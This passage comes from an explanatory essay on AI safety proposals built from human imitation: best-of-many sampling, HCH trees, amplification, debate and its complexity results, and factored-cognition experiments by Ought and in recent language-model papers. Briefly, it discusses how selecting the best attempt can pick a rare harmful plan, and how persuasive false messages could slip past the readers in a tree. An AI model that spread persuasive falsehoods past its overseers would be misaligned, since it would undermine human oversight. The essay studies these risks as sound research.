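A related formula applies when each attempt at a task either succeeds or fails. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Copies | Average rank of the best attempt | Chance of at least one success, if each attempt has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 91% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |
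| 300 | 99.7% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

If each attempt has a small chance p of success, about 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Thirty million copies would therefore probably find an answer that only one attempt in ten million produces. They would never find an answer that the imitated person has no chance of producing. Many short attempts also wouldn't help if the answer needs a single long chain of thought.

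A higher-ranked attempt is not always much better. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above it, so making a hundred times as many attempts adds 1.4 standard deviations. Repetition is most useful when a rare success is worth far more than an ordinary attempt, as in the search for a proof or a serious security flaw.

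Keeping only the best of many attempts at a task also makes imitation less safe, as a quantilizer does, because a rare harmful plan that looks better than the rest is chosen whenever a copy produces it. If a thousand copies each did a separate task instead, the total risk would be about the same, but they would finish a thousand tasks rather than one.

### Recognising the good answer

Running 300 attempts is useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. In mathematics, a computer can often do this. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the October results. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but this takes much less reading than checking the proof. The formal statement of the zeta function result is nine lines long, while the paper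 is 199 pages.

Proofs in ordinary prose need expert readers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the October release because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. A model's confidence is a poor guide to such errors. The news site The Sociable reports that in an earlier test called First Proof, leading models of the time confidently produced proofs for all ten research problems, but only two held up.

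More attempts cannot make up for an unreliable reviewer. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and the reviewer accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the reviewer accepts 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so about one in six accepted answers is right. With a million attempts, the reviewer accepts a thousand times as many answers, but still only about one in six is right.

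In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) looked for bugs in LLVM, a compiler (software that turns programmers' code into machine instructions). He began with a fuzzer, which generates random programs and tests whether compiling them changes what they do. This check is reliable because every bug it reports is a demonstrable fault, but after a while it took hours to find a new one. Lebar then used an unreliable check, having Claude run 50 agents at a time to read LLVM's source code. They reported a bug every four minutes in one part of the compiler and almost two a minute in another, and showed no sign of slowing when he stopped them.

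The agents cost more than $10,000 in a few hours. The bugs they reported were less severe on average than the fuzzer's, and some weren't real bugs, because the agents relied on judgement instead of a test. When Lebar wrote, he had examined only about 30 of their reports. One described a fault that could silently corrupt data and would have been very hard for a fuzzer to find. Days later, after Anthropic released a newer model and a new mode for its coding tool, he estimated that each more serious bug now cost perhaps a fifth as much to find.

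Safety researchers have no tool that can check a new alignment method the way Lean checks a mathematical proof, so with a large batch of proposals, reviewers' time could run out long before computing power does.

### Blind spots that every copy shares

The attempts also have to differ. If a model always chose its most probable next word, a million copies given the same task would all write the same text. Developers avoid this by having models choose words partly at random. But if a task needs an idea that the model would never produce, running more copies won't help.

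Suppose that a share b of tasks lies in the imitator's blind spot, where no attempt ever succeeds, and that each attempt at any other task succeeds with probability p. The chance of solving a randomly chosen task with N copies is

(1 − b) × [1 − (1 − p)^N].

This never exceeds 1 − b, however large N becomes. If b is 40% and p is 1%, 100 copies solve 38% of tasks and 300 copies solve 57%, but no number of copies solves more than 60%.

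A single round of attempts isn't enough to measure the blind spot. Suppose OpenAI's 9.3% success rate came from one attempt at each problem. If the model had the same 9.3% chance on every problem, 25 attempts at each would solve about 91% of them. If it instead always succeeds on the 372 problems it solved and never on the rest, another 24 attempts at each would add nothing. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and repeated runs on the same problems would show where.

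Copies of one person share that person's education, habits and mistakes. If a mathematician never learned topology, none of a thousand copies knows any, but many of a thousand different mathematicians would. A group has a blind spot only where all its members have one. If ten people each had blind spots covering 40% of tasks, and these were unrelated, all ten would miss the same task only about once in 10,000. Real colleagues' blind spots overlap far more than that, since they read the same textbooks and journals, but much less than those of copies.

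Today's agents have the same weakness when they all run on one model. Yoon and colleagues trace the discovery of the DNA repeats to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Every agent in the search had those signals, so any of them could have spotted the pattern. All 950 agents would probably have missed an anomaly that triggered no such signal.

Operators can make attempts more varied by having copies imitate different people, as Cohen's scheme of many households allows, or by telling one copy to look for a proof and another for a counterexample. They can also rule out what earlier attempts have found. Lebar's fuzzer tended to rediscover the same bug in new forms, so he had a language model alter the fuzzer after each discovery. Ruling out earlier finds makes later attempts depend on earlier ones, so the copies are no longer fully independent.

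## What could a tree of imitators answer that one imitator could not?

In HCH, the scheme Cohen compared with his own, a copy can ask another copy a question and read the answer.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described HCH in January 2016. He imagined a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. Given any question, the machine replies exactly as Hugh would reply if he had access to that same machine. So when Hugh consults it, he consults an imitation of himself, which can consult another imitation, and so on without limit. If H(Q, M) stands for Hugh's answer to question Q when he can consult machine M, then HCH is a machine for which

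M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

Christiano wanted a precise meaning for a person's considered judgment, the conclusion they would reach after thinking about a question for as long as it deserves. "What Hugh would say after 10,000 years of thought" is not precise, because nobody knows what such a long life would do to him. HCH avoids this problem by using only short stretches of ordinary work. It seems a reasonable substitute for long thought when that thought consists of many separate checks. For example, someone choosing where to live could spend years comparing safety, prices and parks in every neighbourhood of every city, or could give each comparison to a copy of themselves. Christiano called HCH the best specification he knew of, though he granted it had plenty of problems.

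Training data is also more practical to collect for short stretches of work. Recording 10,000 examples of a person doing a 15-minute task takes 2,500 hours, a little over one working year. Recording 10,000 month-long projects would take about 800 working years.

### The arithmetic of a tree

Suppose each copy works for ten minutes and can ask ten sub-questions. The copy at the top asks ten others, each of them asks ten more, and the copies at the bottom answer without help. With six levels the tree contains

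1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 copies.

Together the copies do about 18,500 hours of work, or nine working years. If all the copies on a level work at the same time, the top copy has its answer in an hour, even at ordinary human speed.

| Levels | Copies | Total labour | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111 | 18.5 hours | 30 minutes |
| 6 | 111,111 | 9 working years | 1 hour |
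| 8 | 11 million | 930 working years | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 10 | 1.1 billion | 93,000 working years | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Each extra level adds only ten minutes but multiplies the number of copies by ten. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips could run 33 to 171 million agents. That would be enough for eight levels but not for ten, because the bottom level alone would then have a billion copies.

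The tree also finishes in an hour only if every copy asks its ten questions at once. If each copy asks five, reads the answers and then asks the other five, the six-level tree takes ten and a half hours. If each copy asks its questions one at a time, the tree takes just over two years of continuous running, as long as a single copy would need to do all the work alone.

### One question, followed through the tree

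*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches how a tree could compare two designs for a public transit system. The top copy asks which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The copy given the cost question then asks about construction, maintenance and how to weigh money spent now against money spent later.

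Suppose the choice is between a tramway and bus lanes. One copy looks up comparable projects and reports that the tramway would cost $1.2 billion to build and the bus lanes $500 million. Another reports running costs of $20 million a year for the trams and $45 million for the buses. Before discounting, the totals over forty years are $2.0 billion for the tramway and $2.3 billion for the bus lanes. But a third copy recommends discounting future costs by 3% a year, which brings the totals to $1.66 billion and $1.54 billion. The cost copy reports that the bus lanes are about $120 million cheaper. The top copy weighs this against the answers about usefulness and risk before choosing.

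No copy had to understand the whole project. But the copy that picked 3% also decided which design counts as cheaper, and the top copy learns this only if the cost copy mentions it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that combining the answers requires value judgments. In a deep tree, copies that never see the final decision will make many of these judgments.

### Messages and memory

In the basic version of the scheme, now called weak HCH, each copy answers a question and is then discarded. Christiano later proposed strong HCH, whose copies can hold conversations. Ought, a research nonprofit that worked on these ideas, explains the main additions in its guide *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*.

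Copies can pass each other pointers, which are short labels that stand for pieces of data. A copy with fifteen minutes can't read a list of a million names, but it can pass on one label for the first half and another for the second. Their messages can then refer to far more material than any one copy could read.

Strong HCH also allows follow-up questions to a copy that remembers the conversation. The top copy in the transit example could ask whether the ranking would change at a discount rate of 1%. The cost copy would redo the sum and find that the tramway is now about $120 million cheaper. Pointers can refer to copies as well as data, so a copy can ask the same saved state of a colleague several follow-ups. Ought notes that real people cannot be rewound like this, so a trial with human workers has to rely on written notes. Software imitators could be rewound if operators saved the imitators'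 memory.

Ought also considers keeping every copy's notes open to changes after it has answered. Later copies could then improve any part of the tree, and correcting a part would mark the answers that depend on it as out of date. In a plain tree, by contrast, a mistake by the top copy ruins the final answer, however good the work below it was.

### What the complexity results prove

We can use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need, to describe mathematically how much a tree adds. An algorithm takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because such a program can reuse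 its memory, it may run for an exponential number of steps, for example a number that doubles with each extra symbol in the question.

Working out who wins a board game with perfect play is a typical PSPACE problem if the length of the game is limited. A tree of copies can solve it by having each copy take a position and ask other copies, for every legal move, whether the opponent would win from there. If at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, the copy answers that the player to move can win. Each copy does very little work, and the tree is only as deep as the game is long. But the number of copies grows exponentially with the length of the game. With ten legal moves per turn and twenty turns, the bottom level has 10^20 copies. A single computer could search the same tree with little memory, by storing only the line of play it is examining, but it would take far longer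 because it would have to visit all those positions one after another.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, identify PSPACE with the problems a polynomial-time answerer can solve through recursion of polynomial depth. They mainly study a related method, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges, and show how it could settle the number of primes up to some large limit. A tree would halve the range at each level until every copy at the bottom tests one number. If the limit is 2^60, that takes 60 levels and about 10^18 copies. In a debate, one system states the total and the totals for each half, and its opponent picks the half it considers wrong. After 60 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test without checking the rest of the tree.

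The honest system still has to find the right totals, which may take an exponential amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses this problem for debates about what an AI system would do. In its protocols, the honest side can win by simulating only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side simulates exponentially many.

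HCH itself has no limit on depth, which makes it more powerful in theory. Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), treats the human as a polynomial-time algorithm and asks which problems a perfectly trained model would get right. In his first proof, each question contains the entire memory of a running program. The copy that receives it carries out one step and passes the updated memory to the next copy, until the program finishes and its result travels back up the tree. Each message must be short enough to read, so the method covers PSPACE.

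A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, extends the result to EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time, even if they also need exponential memory. Each copy asks the next what one memory location held at one moment, instead of passing on the whole memory. The next copy works out the answer from what a few neighbouring locations held one step earlier. These questions stay short because an address is much smaller than the memory. The trillionth location, for example, has a thirteen-digit address. This method needs an exponentially long chain of questions. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* uses the pointers of strong HCH to reach R, the class of all yes-or-no problems that a program can settle in finite time.

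A commenter on the post objected that nobody can build such machines. If physical computers can solve only problems in P, no real model will reach the perfect behaviour in the proofs, so showing that perfect behaviour is safe does not show that real models are. Another commenter replied that the classes are only an analogy, since they describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, while people have fixed limits. He said he could solve small examples of a problem thought to be outside P but could not multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. Irving and colleagues also call their results analogies and do not expect practical training to achieve all of PSPACE.

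Even as an analogy, the results leave out the hardest part of research, which is finding a method that works. Hubinger's proofs assume that Hugh already has a program that solves the problem and only needs the copies to run it. The tree may be unable to invent that program, even if it can run any program it is given.

### Replacing the tree with one model

Christiano proposes alternating amplification and distillation to get the benefits of a large tree without running one. In amplification, a person answers a question with the help of several copies of the current model. In distillation, developers train the model to give the resulting answer without the person or the other copies. The person then works with the improved model on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

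At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only the questions they could answer alone, and the model learns those answers. The person can then split slightly harder questions into parts that the model can handle, and the model learns the combined answers too. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree that the model stands in for, while the compute needed to run the model stays about the same. If everything works, Christiano and colleagues write, the final model approximates "an exponentially large team of copies" of the person.

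One test of this used five small computing problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one problem, the model is given a fixed way of reordering up to 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions. The program splits 32 repetitions into two sets of 16, each of those into two sets of 8, and so on. Once the model has learned to do 16 repetitions in a single step, the program needs to call it only twice to do 32.

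Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers to learn to solve these problems, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split them. Amplification learned almost as quickly but used about twice as much computation per question. Christiano and colleagues caution that the tests do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world problems.

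Copies in an amplification tree don't need to work together as productively as a company's staff. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, so in principle amplification can handle tasks whose steps must be done in sequence. But distillation removes part of the original case for imitation. Each step in the tree is human-like and can be read by an operator, whereas the distilled model gives the answer in one go, possibly by a completely different method. It also imitates the output of an organisation that never existed. The fact that no human has ever done some terrible thing is therefore much weaker evidence that this model won't.

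### More than one machine can fit the definition

The equation M(Q) = H(Q, M) has the machine on both sides, so it may have several solutions, called fixed points. Suppose Hugh is asked whether a bridge design is safe and doesn't know, so he asks the machine that question and repeats its answer. A machine that answers yes satisfies the equation, and so does one that answers no. The same happens if he asks a second question whose answer depends on the answer to the first. If Hugh always gives the opposite of the machine's answer, no machine with a definite answer satisfies the equation.

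A limit on depth removes the ambiguity. Let M₀ be a machine that always answers "I don't know", let M₁ answer as Hugh would with access to M₀, let M₂ answer as he would with access to M₁, and so on. If Hugh's behaviour is fixed, so is every machine in the series. Hugh can still forward the bridge question, but it eventually reaches M₀, so he gets back "I don't know" instead of an arbitrary yes. Ought describes a practical version in which each question comes with a budget of calls, which the copy answering it divides among its sub-questions. Hubinger's proofs avoid loops in another way, because each question either brings the simulated program closer to its end or goes one step further back towards its beginning.

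Amplification tends to build up answers in the same order, starting with the questions a person can answer alone. But it doesn't guarantee a sensible answer to a question that people only pass along. No demonstration ever corrects the model's answer, so an arbitrary one from early in training may persist.

### Ramanujan and the slow growth of expertise

Some knowledge takes years to absorb, which is a problem if no copy works for more than a day. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is the usual test case. A friend once read him a magazine puzzle about a street of 50 to 500 houses, numbered from 1. The numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan immediately dictated a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that gave the solution for this street and for every other street length that has one. He said he had known at once what form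 the answer would take.

A tree can easily solve the printed puzzle by assigning each of the 451 possible street lengths to a copy. The copy given a street of 288 houses reports that house 204 works. But Ramanujan's general solution came from years of familiarity with continued fractions. It is unclear what sub-questions would produce that familiarity, or how a copy without it would know to ask about continued fractions.

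A defender of HCH can answer that the tree may reach the same result in another way. A few lines of algebra turn the puzzle into (2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1, where n is the number of houses and x is the special house. A copy could ask others to search textbooks for equations of this form, and they would find the method Ramanujan used. This works here because mathematicians had already written the method down in a form that a trained reader can learn quickly.

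An imitation of Ramanujan would have his intuitions from its first minute, so the objection applies to new fields that nobody has mastered yet, rather than to expertise the imitated person already has. Those new fields are where safety researchers would most want help. Copies could pass on notes, but reading them takes time, and the writer may be unable to put an intuition into words. Giving each copy months instead of minutes would help with both problems, but would lose the cheap training data that made HCH attractive.

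### Yudkowsky's challenges

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, accepted that exact imitation would avoid many of the usual dangers of reinforcement learning, but doubted that a tree of short-lived copies could be both capable and safe. He imagined copies that start out knowing only arithmetic and run for a day, long enough to learn algebra. The only way he could see for them to invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus, was by blindly carrying out the steps of some larger program.

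He compares the tree to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. The man's taste in food doesn't affect what the room orders from a Chinese menu. Likewise, if no copy understands what the tree as a whole is doing, the copies' decency can't prevent harm, because none of them can tell which step to refuse. In Hubinger's proofs, for example, each copy updates a small piece of a program's memory and doesn't need to know what the program is for.

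Christiano agreed that a system made of well-meaning parts isn't automatically well-meaning. He thought the danger came from particular kinds of optimisation, such as searching for whatever output will win approval, so the tree has to become more capable without introducing such a search. He thought most of the disagreement came from different views of how far people can split up thinking, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

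They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the Go program that Christiano used as a model for amplification. AlphaGo looks ahead to find better moves, trains its network to play them directly, and then looks ahead again with the stronger network. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who won, so training has an outside standard. HCH has only Hugh's judgment, and if that settles on a mistake, extra levels will repeat it. Christiano conceded that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an unlimited time, but he expected people to reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

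Yudkowsky also raised objections about errors in the imitation itself. But he conceded that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano would reduce the problem with the tree's structure, and he believed it could do good things. Much of his criticism therefore applies to workers who last a day, which the training of HCH calls for. That part does not apply to Wyeth's plan for a single long-lived researcher.

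### A fixed tree or a flexible hierarchy

In the transit example, the copies comparing costs and the copies comparing usefulness both need a forecast of passenger numbers. In a plain tree, the two groups can't talk to each other, so each makes its own forecast, and the figures may differ. Ought's guide suggests storing answers for reuse, which helps if both branches ask exactly the same question. In Cohen's flexible hierarchy, a manager would notice the overlap and give both teams the same forecaster.

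Cohen thought a difference in training mattered more. As he understood HCH, it learns from a real person who consults the latest version of the machine. If that person always acts as the manager, nobody demonstrates the work a manager would delegate, such as making a good spreadsheet for the manager to read. In *Just Imitate Humans?* he concluded that HCH's abilities would depend heavily on which tasks the designers chose for training. Christiano and colleagues accept a similar requirement, that the designers must make sure the training questions cover every kind of sub-question that may come up. Cohen's imitators could instead request a demonstration of either managing or making spreadsheets.

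A fixed tree is easier to analyse and inspect. In weak HCH, a copy's answer depends only on its question and the replies it received, so an investigator can trace a mistake by following messages down the tree. Tracing a mistake is harder in Cohen's hierarchy, where workers remember earlier jobs and managers change who reports to whom. A tree of 111,111 copies has 111,110 links, while a hierarchy of the same size in which managers may connect any two copies has more than six billion possible links. Someone has to decide which of those to use, and the household Cohen planned to record would have no experience of running an organisation that large.

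## Can hard thinking be split into short, self-contained pieces?

A tree of copies is only useful if somebody can split the problem into pieces that short-lived copies can handle. Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small questions that people can answer without knowing the whole. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives a simple example. To estimate how many cells a tiny frog contains, one person finds the volume of the frog, another finds the volume of a cell, and a third divides the first number by the second. The first two don't need to know about each other, or why anybody wants the numbers.

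In its strong form, the factored cognition hypothesis is that people can split any cognitive task repeatedly until only self-contained sub-tasks remain, each taking one person about ten minutes. A sub-task is self-contained only if somebody who has never seen the original task can do it. Someone working on part of a physics problem shouldn't even need to know that it concerns physics. Ordinary division of labour is less strict. An engineer who designs a car's brakes knows that the product is a car, and can ask a colleague how much it will weigh.

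"Any" is just as demanding, because the splitting has to work at every level. If one sub-question deep in the tree takes a month of continuous thought, no number of ten-minute workers can answer it. The weaker claim that many useful tasks split well is much easier to believe, and it might be enough for jobs such as the monitoring Cohen had in mind.

### The relay experiment

From September to November 2018, Ought tried a loose version of the idea with programmers. They worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles to solve by writing short programs. The first programmer read the problem, wrote notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor, and stopped after ten minutes. The next programmer continued from there. The chain of programmers ended when somebody found the answer, which the website can check automatically.

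Every player could read the original problem, so the pieces were not strictly self-contained. But ten minutes is barely enough to understand a complicated puzzle, let alone make progress on it, so to succeed, players had to leave each other tasks that needed little background.

In total, 103 programmers volunteered and started 40 problems. The chain was longer than five people for 25 of them. After 48 hours of combined work, the programmers had solved four. Ought thought that one of them working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

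Twelve hours of work per solved problem is eight times the top of that range, but the figure makes the relay look worse than it was because it includes time spent on problems the players never finished. A slightly earlier count in Ought (2018) gives 281 turns, or about seven per problem, so the average problem received about 70 minutes of work. That might not have been enough for a single programmer either. Ought warned against comparing relay times directly with its solo estimates, since most of the relay problems would have taken longer to solve.

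The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on a problem about numbers that contain every digit and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program recorded the digits it had used, but a mistake in one line left out the first digit. The bug was still there when the last player finished. Each player had only ten minutes to understand the whole program and find the bug.

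Other chains went better. One problem took three quick turns, and on another, thirteen turns produced an answer off by only a hundred-millionth. One participant remembered opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading them. The same participant made good progress when given a definite task in the notes, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do without knowing what the test is for.

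Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than solo work on this kind of problem. It had not carefully compared the relay with solo programmers, and the players might have improved with practice. Ought also said that some players could not have solved the problems alone, so splitting the work did not cause every failure. Players also needed several turns to learn to spend part of their time preparing the next person's work, instead of getting as far as they could themselves.

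### Trees of questions, then trees of arguments

In the same period, Ought held seven one-hour sessions in which 7 to 10 people answered questions by splitting them into a tree of smaller pieces, usually with 90 seconds for each piece. Most of the questions were reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. One person needs 5 to 10 minutes to answer one, but the group needed at least one to two hours. The participants finished only a few, though Ought was confident that they could learn to solve them reliably with more time and practice.

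This overhead might be acceptable for imitators, because copies take few resources to run and developers could train a model to give the tree's answer directly. A tree that never reaches an answer is a worse problem.

Ought found that splitting up any interesting task produced enormous trees of subtasks, so in 2019 it began splitting up the job of checking answers instead. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a sudoku, and this approach can use experts who already produce good answers. In these experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to work out which of two experts was honest about a longer text. The judge could ask up to six questions, and other judges settled any disputes about the replies in the same way. These trees also grew large, and Ought describes one that had no final answer after more than two months and 195 assignments completed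 by 22 people.

Ought (2020) reports a smaller experiment that gave clearer numbers. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step of this argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed.

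Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full argument, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it classified 69% correctly. But Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the results, and accuracy fell as low as 55% under other settings. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps. Requiring every step to pass also rejects many sound arguments. If judges pass each valid step 90% of the time, a sound four-step argument passes only 66% of the time.

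Some errors happened because people saw only one piece at a time. In one case, the false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Several remarks elsewhere in the review made this clear, but no short quotation did. A judge who had read the whole review would probably not have made the mistake.

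### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, expected the relay to fail. In a deliberately one-sided essay, he argued that people are generally bad at splitting problems and that anyone who has worked in a technology company knows it. He warned that the essay was harsher than his considered view.

One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who doesn't know the law and needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know the business. Both want a good contract and can ask each other as many questions as they like. He still expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would write a much better one. People have had this problem for centuries, along with strong financial reasons to solve it.

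An engineer with similar doubts described projects where ten people constantly had to explain their parts to each other. The best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and the best solution to a chip problem was sometimes realising that the customer needed something else. The engineer expected such a project to collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

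Wentworth accepts that assembly lines and competitive markets split production well, but he thinks the usual plan for making AI safe with a tree requires every sub-problem of alignment to split, because one that doesn't can block the whole project. If each sub-problem independently had a 99% chance of splitting well, a project with 100 of them would have a 37% chance of meeting no obstacle, and a project with 500 would have less than a 1% chance. In practice, there may be a way around an obstacle, or a copy may be able to work on it for a year, so the objection is strongest against trees that allow only short-lived workers.

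Wentworth also worries about which messages reach the top of a large tree. A copy near the bottom might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next copy passes it on, even if it is false. This can happen without any copy intending harm, because the messages that reach the top are the ones that copies want to repeat.

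If one in 10,000 of the 100,000 copies on the bottom level of the six-level tree writes a false but gripping message, there will be ten such messages, and each must get past five readers to enter the final answer. If every reader passes such a message on nine times in ten, about six of the ten will get through. By contrast, if readers catch ordinary mistakes nine times in ten, they will almost certainly catch even a thousand of them before the final answer.

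Nobody has measured such rates in a deep tree, but Ought's film-review judges were too trusting. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. Wentworth said he would be more optimistic if copies could run experiments, because then a persuasive argument would also have to pass a test.

### Would copies work together better than colleagues?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who is sceptical of HCH, replied that human firms are a poor guide to how copies of one person would work together. Economists attribute most of the inefficiency of firms to their members' differing interests. Employees, for example, exaggerate their contributions to get more credit. Copies that share a goal have no such reason to mislead each other, so much of the waste that Wentworth had seen at work might disappear.

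Wentworth answered that assigning credit is also an information problem. A group has to find out which contribution made a project succeed before it can decide what to do more of, and this is hard even if everybody is honest. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

Another participant in the exchange gave an example from a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted each other, but spent hours every week negotiating what each could safely do. They then agreed that anyone could do anything for a fee of one dollar per one-in-a-million chance of infection, which ended most of the negotiation. Their interests had already been close, but nobody could easily tell how much an outing was worth to somebody else.

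Dai agreed that such information is costly to collect, but pointed out that a tree has, in theory, unlimited free labour to collect it. He asked why shared goals and free labour would not be enough. Wentworth came closest to answering when he said that the tree would have to design its own incentives and monitoring, which he considered about as difficult as alignment. Neither had evidence from an organisation of copies.

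The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played, but was more hopeful about copies of an AI. A company has to teach its working methods to every employee, whereas developers could prepare one imitator thoroughly and then copy it. Wentworth found this the most convincing difference, and suggested testing it by giving people elaborate methods to practise. The difference is directly relevant to the relay, where most players left before they had learned how to help the next person.

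Wentworth also expected a society of copies of himself to do reasonably well, mainly because they would refuse to form a giant bureaucracy. They would work in small teams, discuss results on forums, and offer rewards for solved problems. This arrangement is much closer to Cohen's flexible hierarchy than to HCH.

### Language models that split their work

Language models have since let researchers test far more workers than Ought could recruit. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or just over a million. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong would usually fail within the first few hundred.

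Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy that saw only what it needed for that move. For every move they collected answers from several copies until one answer led every other by k votes. If each copy is right with probability p and all the wrong copies agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If each vote has a 99% chance of being right and an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the chance of completing all the moves without an error is about 34%. Requiring a four-vote lead raises it to 99%. The system completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models.

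Such voting might have saved the 41-player relay, but voting has two requirements that the relay did not meet. The answers must be short enough to compare exactly, and the right answer must be more common than any particular wrong one. If most copies make the same mistake, voting makes that mistake almost certain. The researchers also decided in advance what counts as one step, and did not settle how a system could find a good split for itself.

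In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the model decides how to split a long text. A program stores the text outside the model and gives the model only its length and opening. The model then writes code to cut up the text and send pieces to other copies. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 at the top and a smaller version of it for the copies, which could call further copies up to three levels below the top. The scores below are out of 100.

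| Task | GPT-5 alone | Stored text, no copies | One level of copies | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of computer code | 24 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91 | 92 | 92 |
| Questions that depend on nearly every line | 44 | 36 | 56 | 57 | 58 |
| Questions that depend on nearly every pair of entries | 0.1 | 44 | 58 | 66 | 76 |

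On the first two tasks, most of the gain comes from storing the text outside the model rather than from using copies. GPT-5 alone failed every research question because the documents were too long for it to read. A standard coding agent that kept the text in a file scored 64 and 94 on the two tasks, about as well as the trees.

That agent scored only 5 on the questions about pairs, where extra levels helped most. A thousand entries form almost half a million pairs, so a model cannot list every comparison in its instructions, but a few lines of code can send them all out. But the test had only 20 such questions, so the differences between neighbouring levels are uncertain. Copies also did not help every model. One level of copies reduced the open model Qwen3-Coder's score on the code questions from 66 to 56.

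Real tasks rarely come as one long text. In *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents split tasks until each part matched a software tool that could carry it out. They looked up tools as needed instead of reading every description at the start. Their success rates were up to 40 percentage points higher than those of the other methods tested.

Models can also learn the habit that relay players took several turns to learn. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes training a model to solve one task in a chain and hand the next to a fresh copy. Each new task unlocks only after the previous answer passes a check, and the instructions forbid the model from solving the next task itself. But the chains are already divided into tasks, so this training does not teach a model where to split a problem.

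### Which tasks split well

The Towers of Hanoi and the questions about pairs both split easily because the parts are obvious in advance, each part has a short answer, and a simple rule combines the answers. *Factored Cognition*, a 2018 talk by Ought's founder Andreas Stuhlmüller, puts arithmetic, operations on lists and rough numerical estimates in the same group. He was fairly optimistic that working out causes from data could also be split, because known methods already divide it into steps that each make sense alone.

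Even a task that splits cleanly may not be worth splitting. *GSM8K* is a set of school mathematics problems that a model can solve in one go. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) reports that a model reasoning step by step in a single answer got 93.2% of them right with about 400 tokens per problem. Planning sub-tasks and carrying them out in separate calls got 92.3% right and used six times as many tokens.

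A problem is harder to split when its parts affect each other. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) points out that rewarding a model for solved sub-tasks gives it no information about whether it chose the right ones. The paper's remedy is to train the same model to write criteria for judging the work it has delegated. This made little difference when the sub-tasks were nearly independent, but helped when one depended on another or when several changed the same data.

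In his talk, Stuhlmüller singled out problems whose solutions, like Ramanujan's, rely on concepts people learn over a long time. His example was an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook, which a group has to solve without anyone spending more than 15 minutes on it. He said it was not entirely clear to him how the group could replace the intuitions a reader builds up in the earlier chapters.

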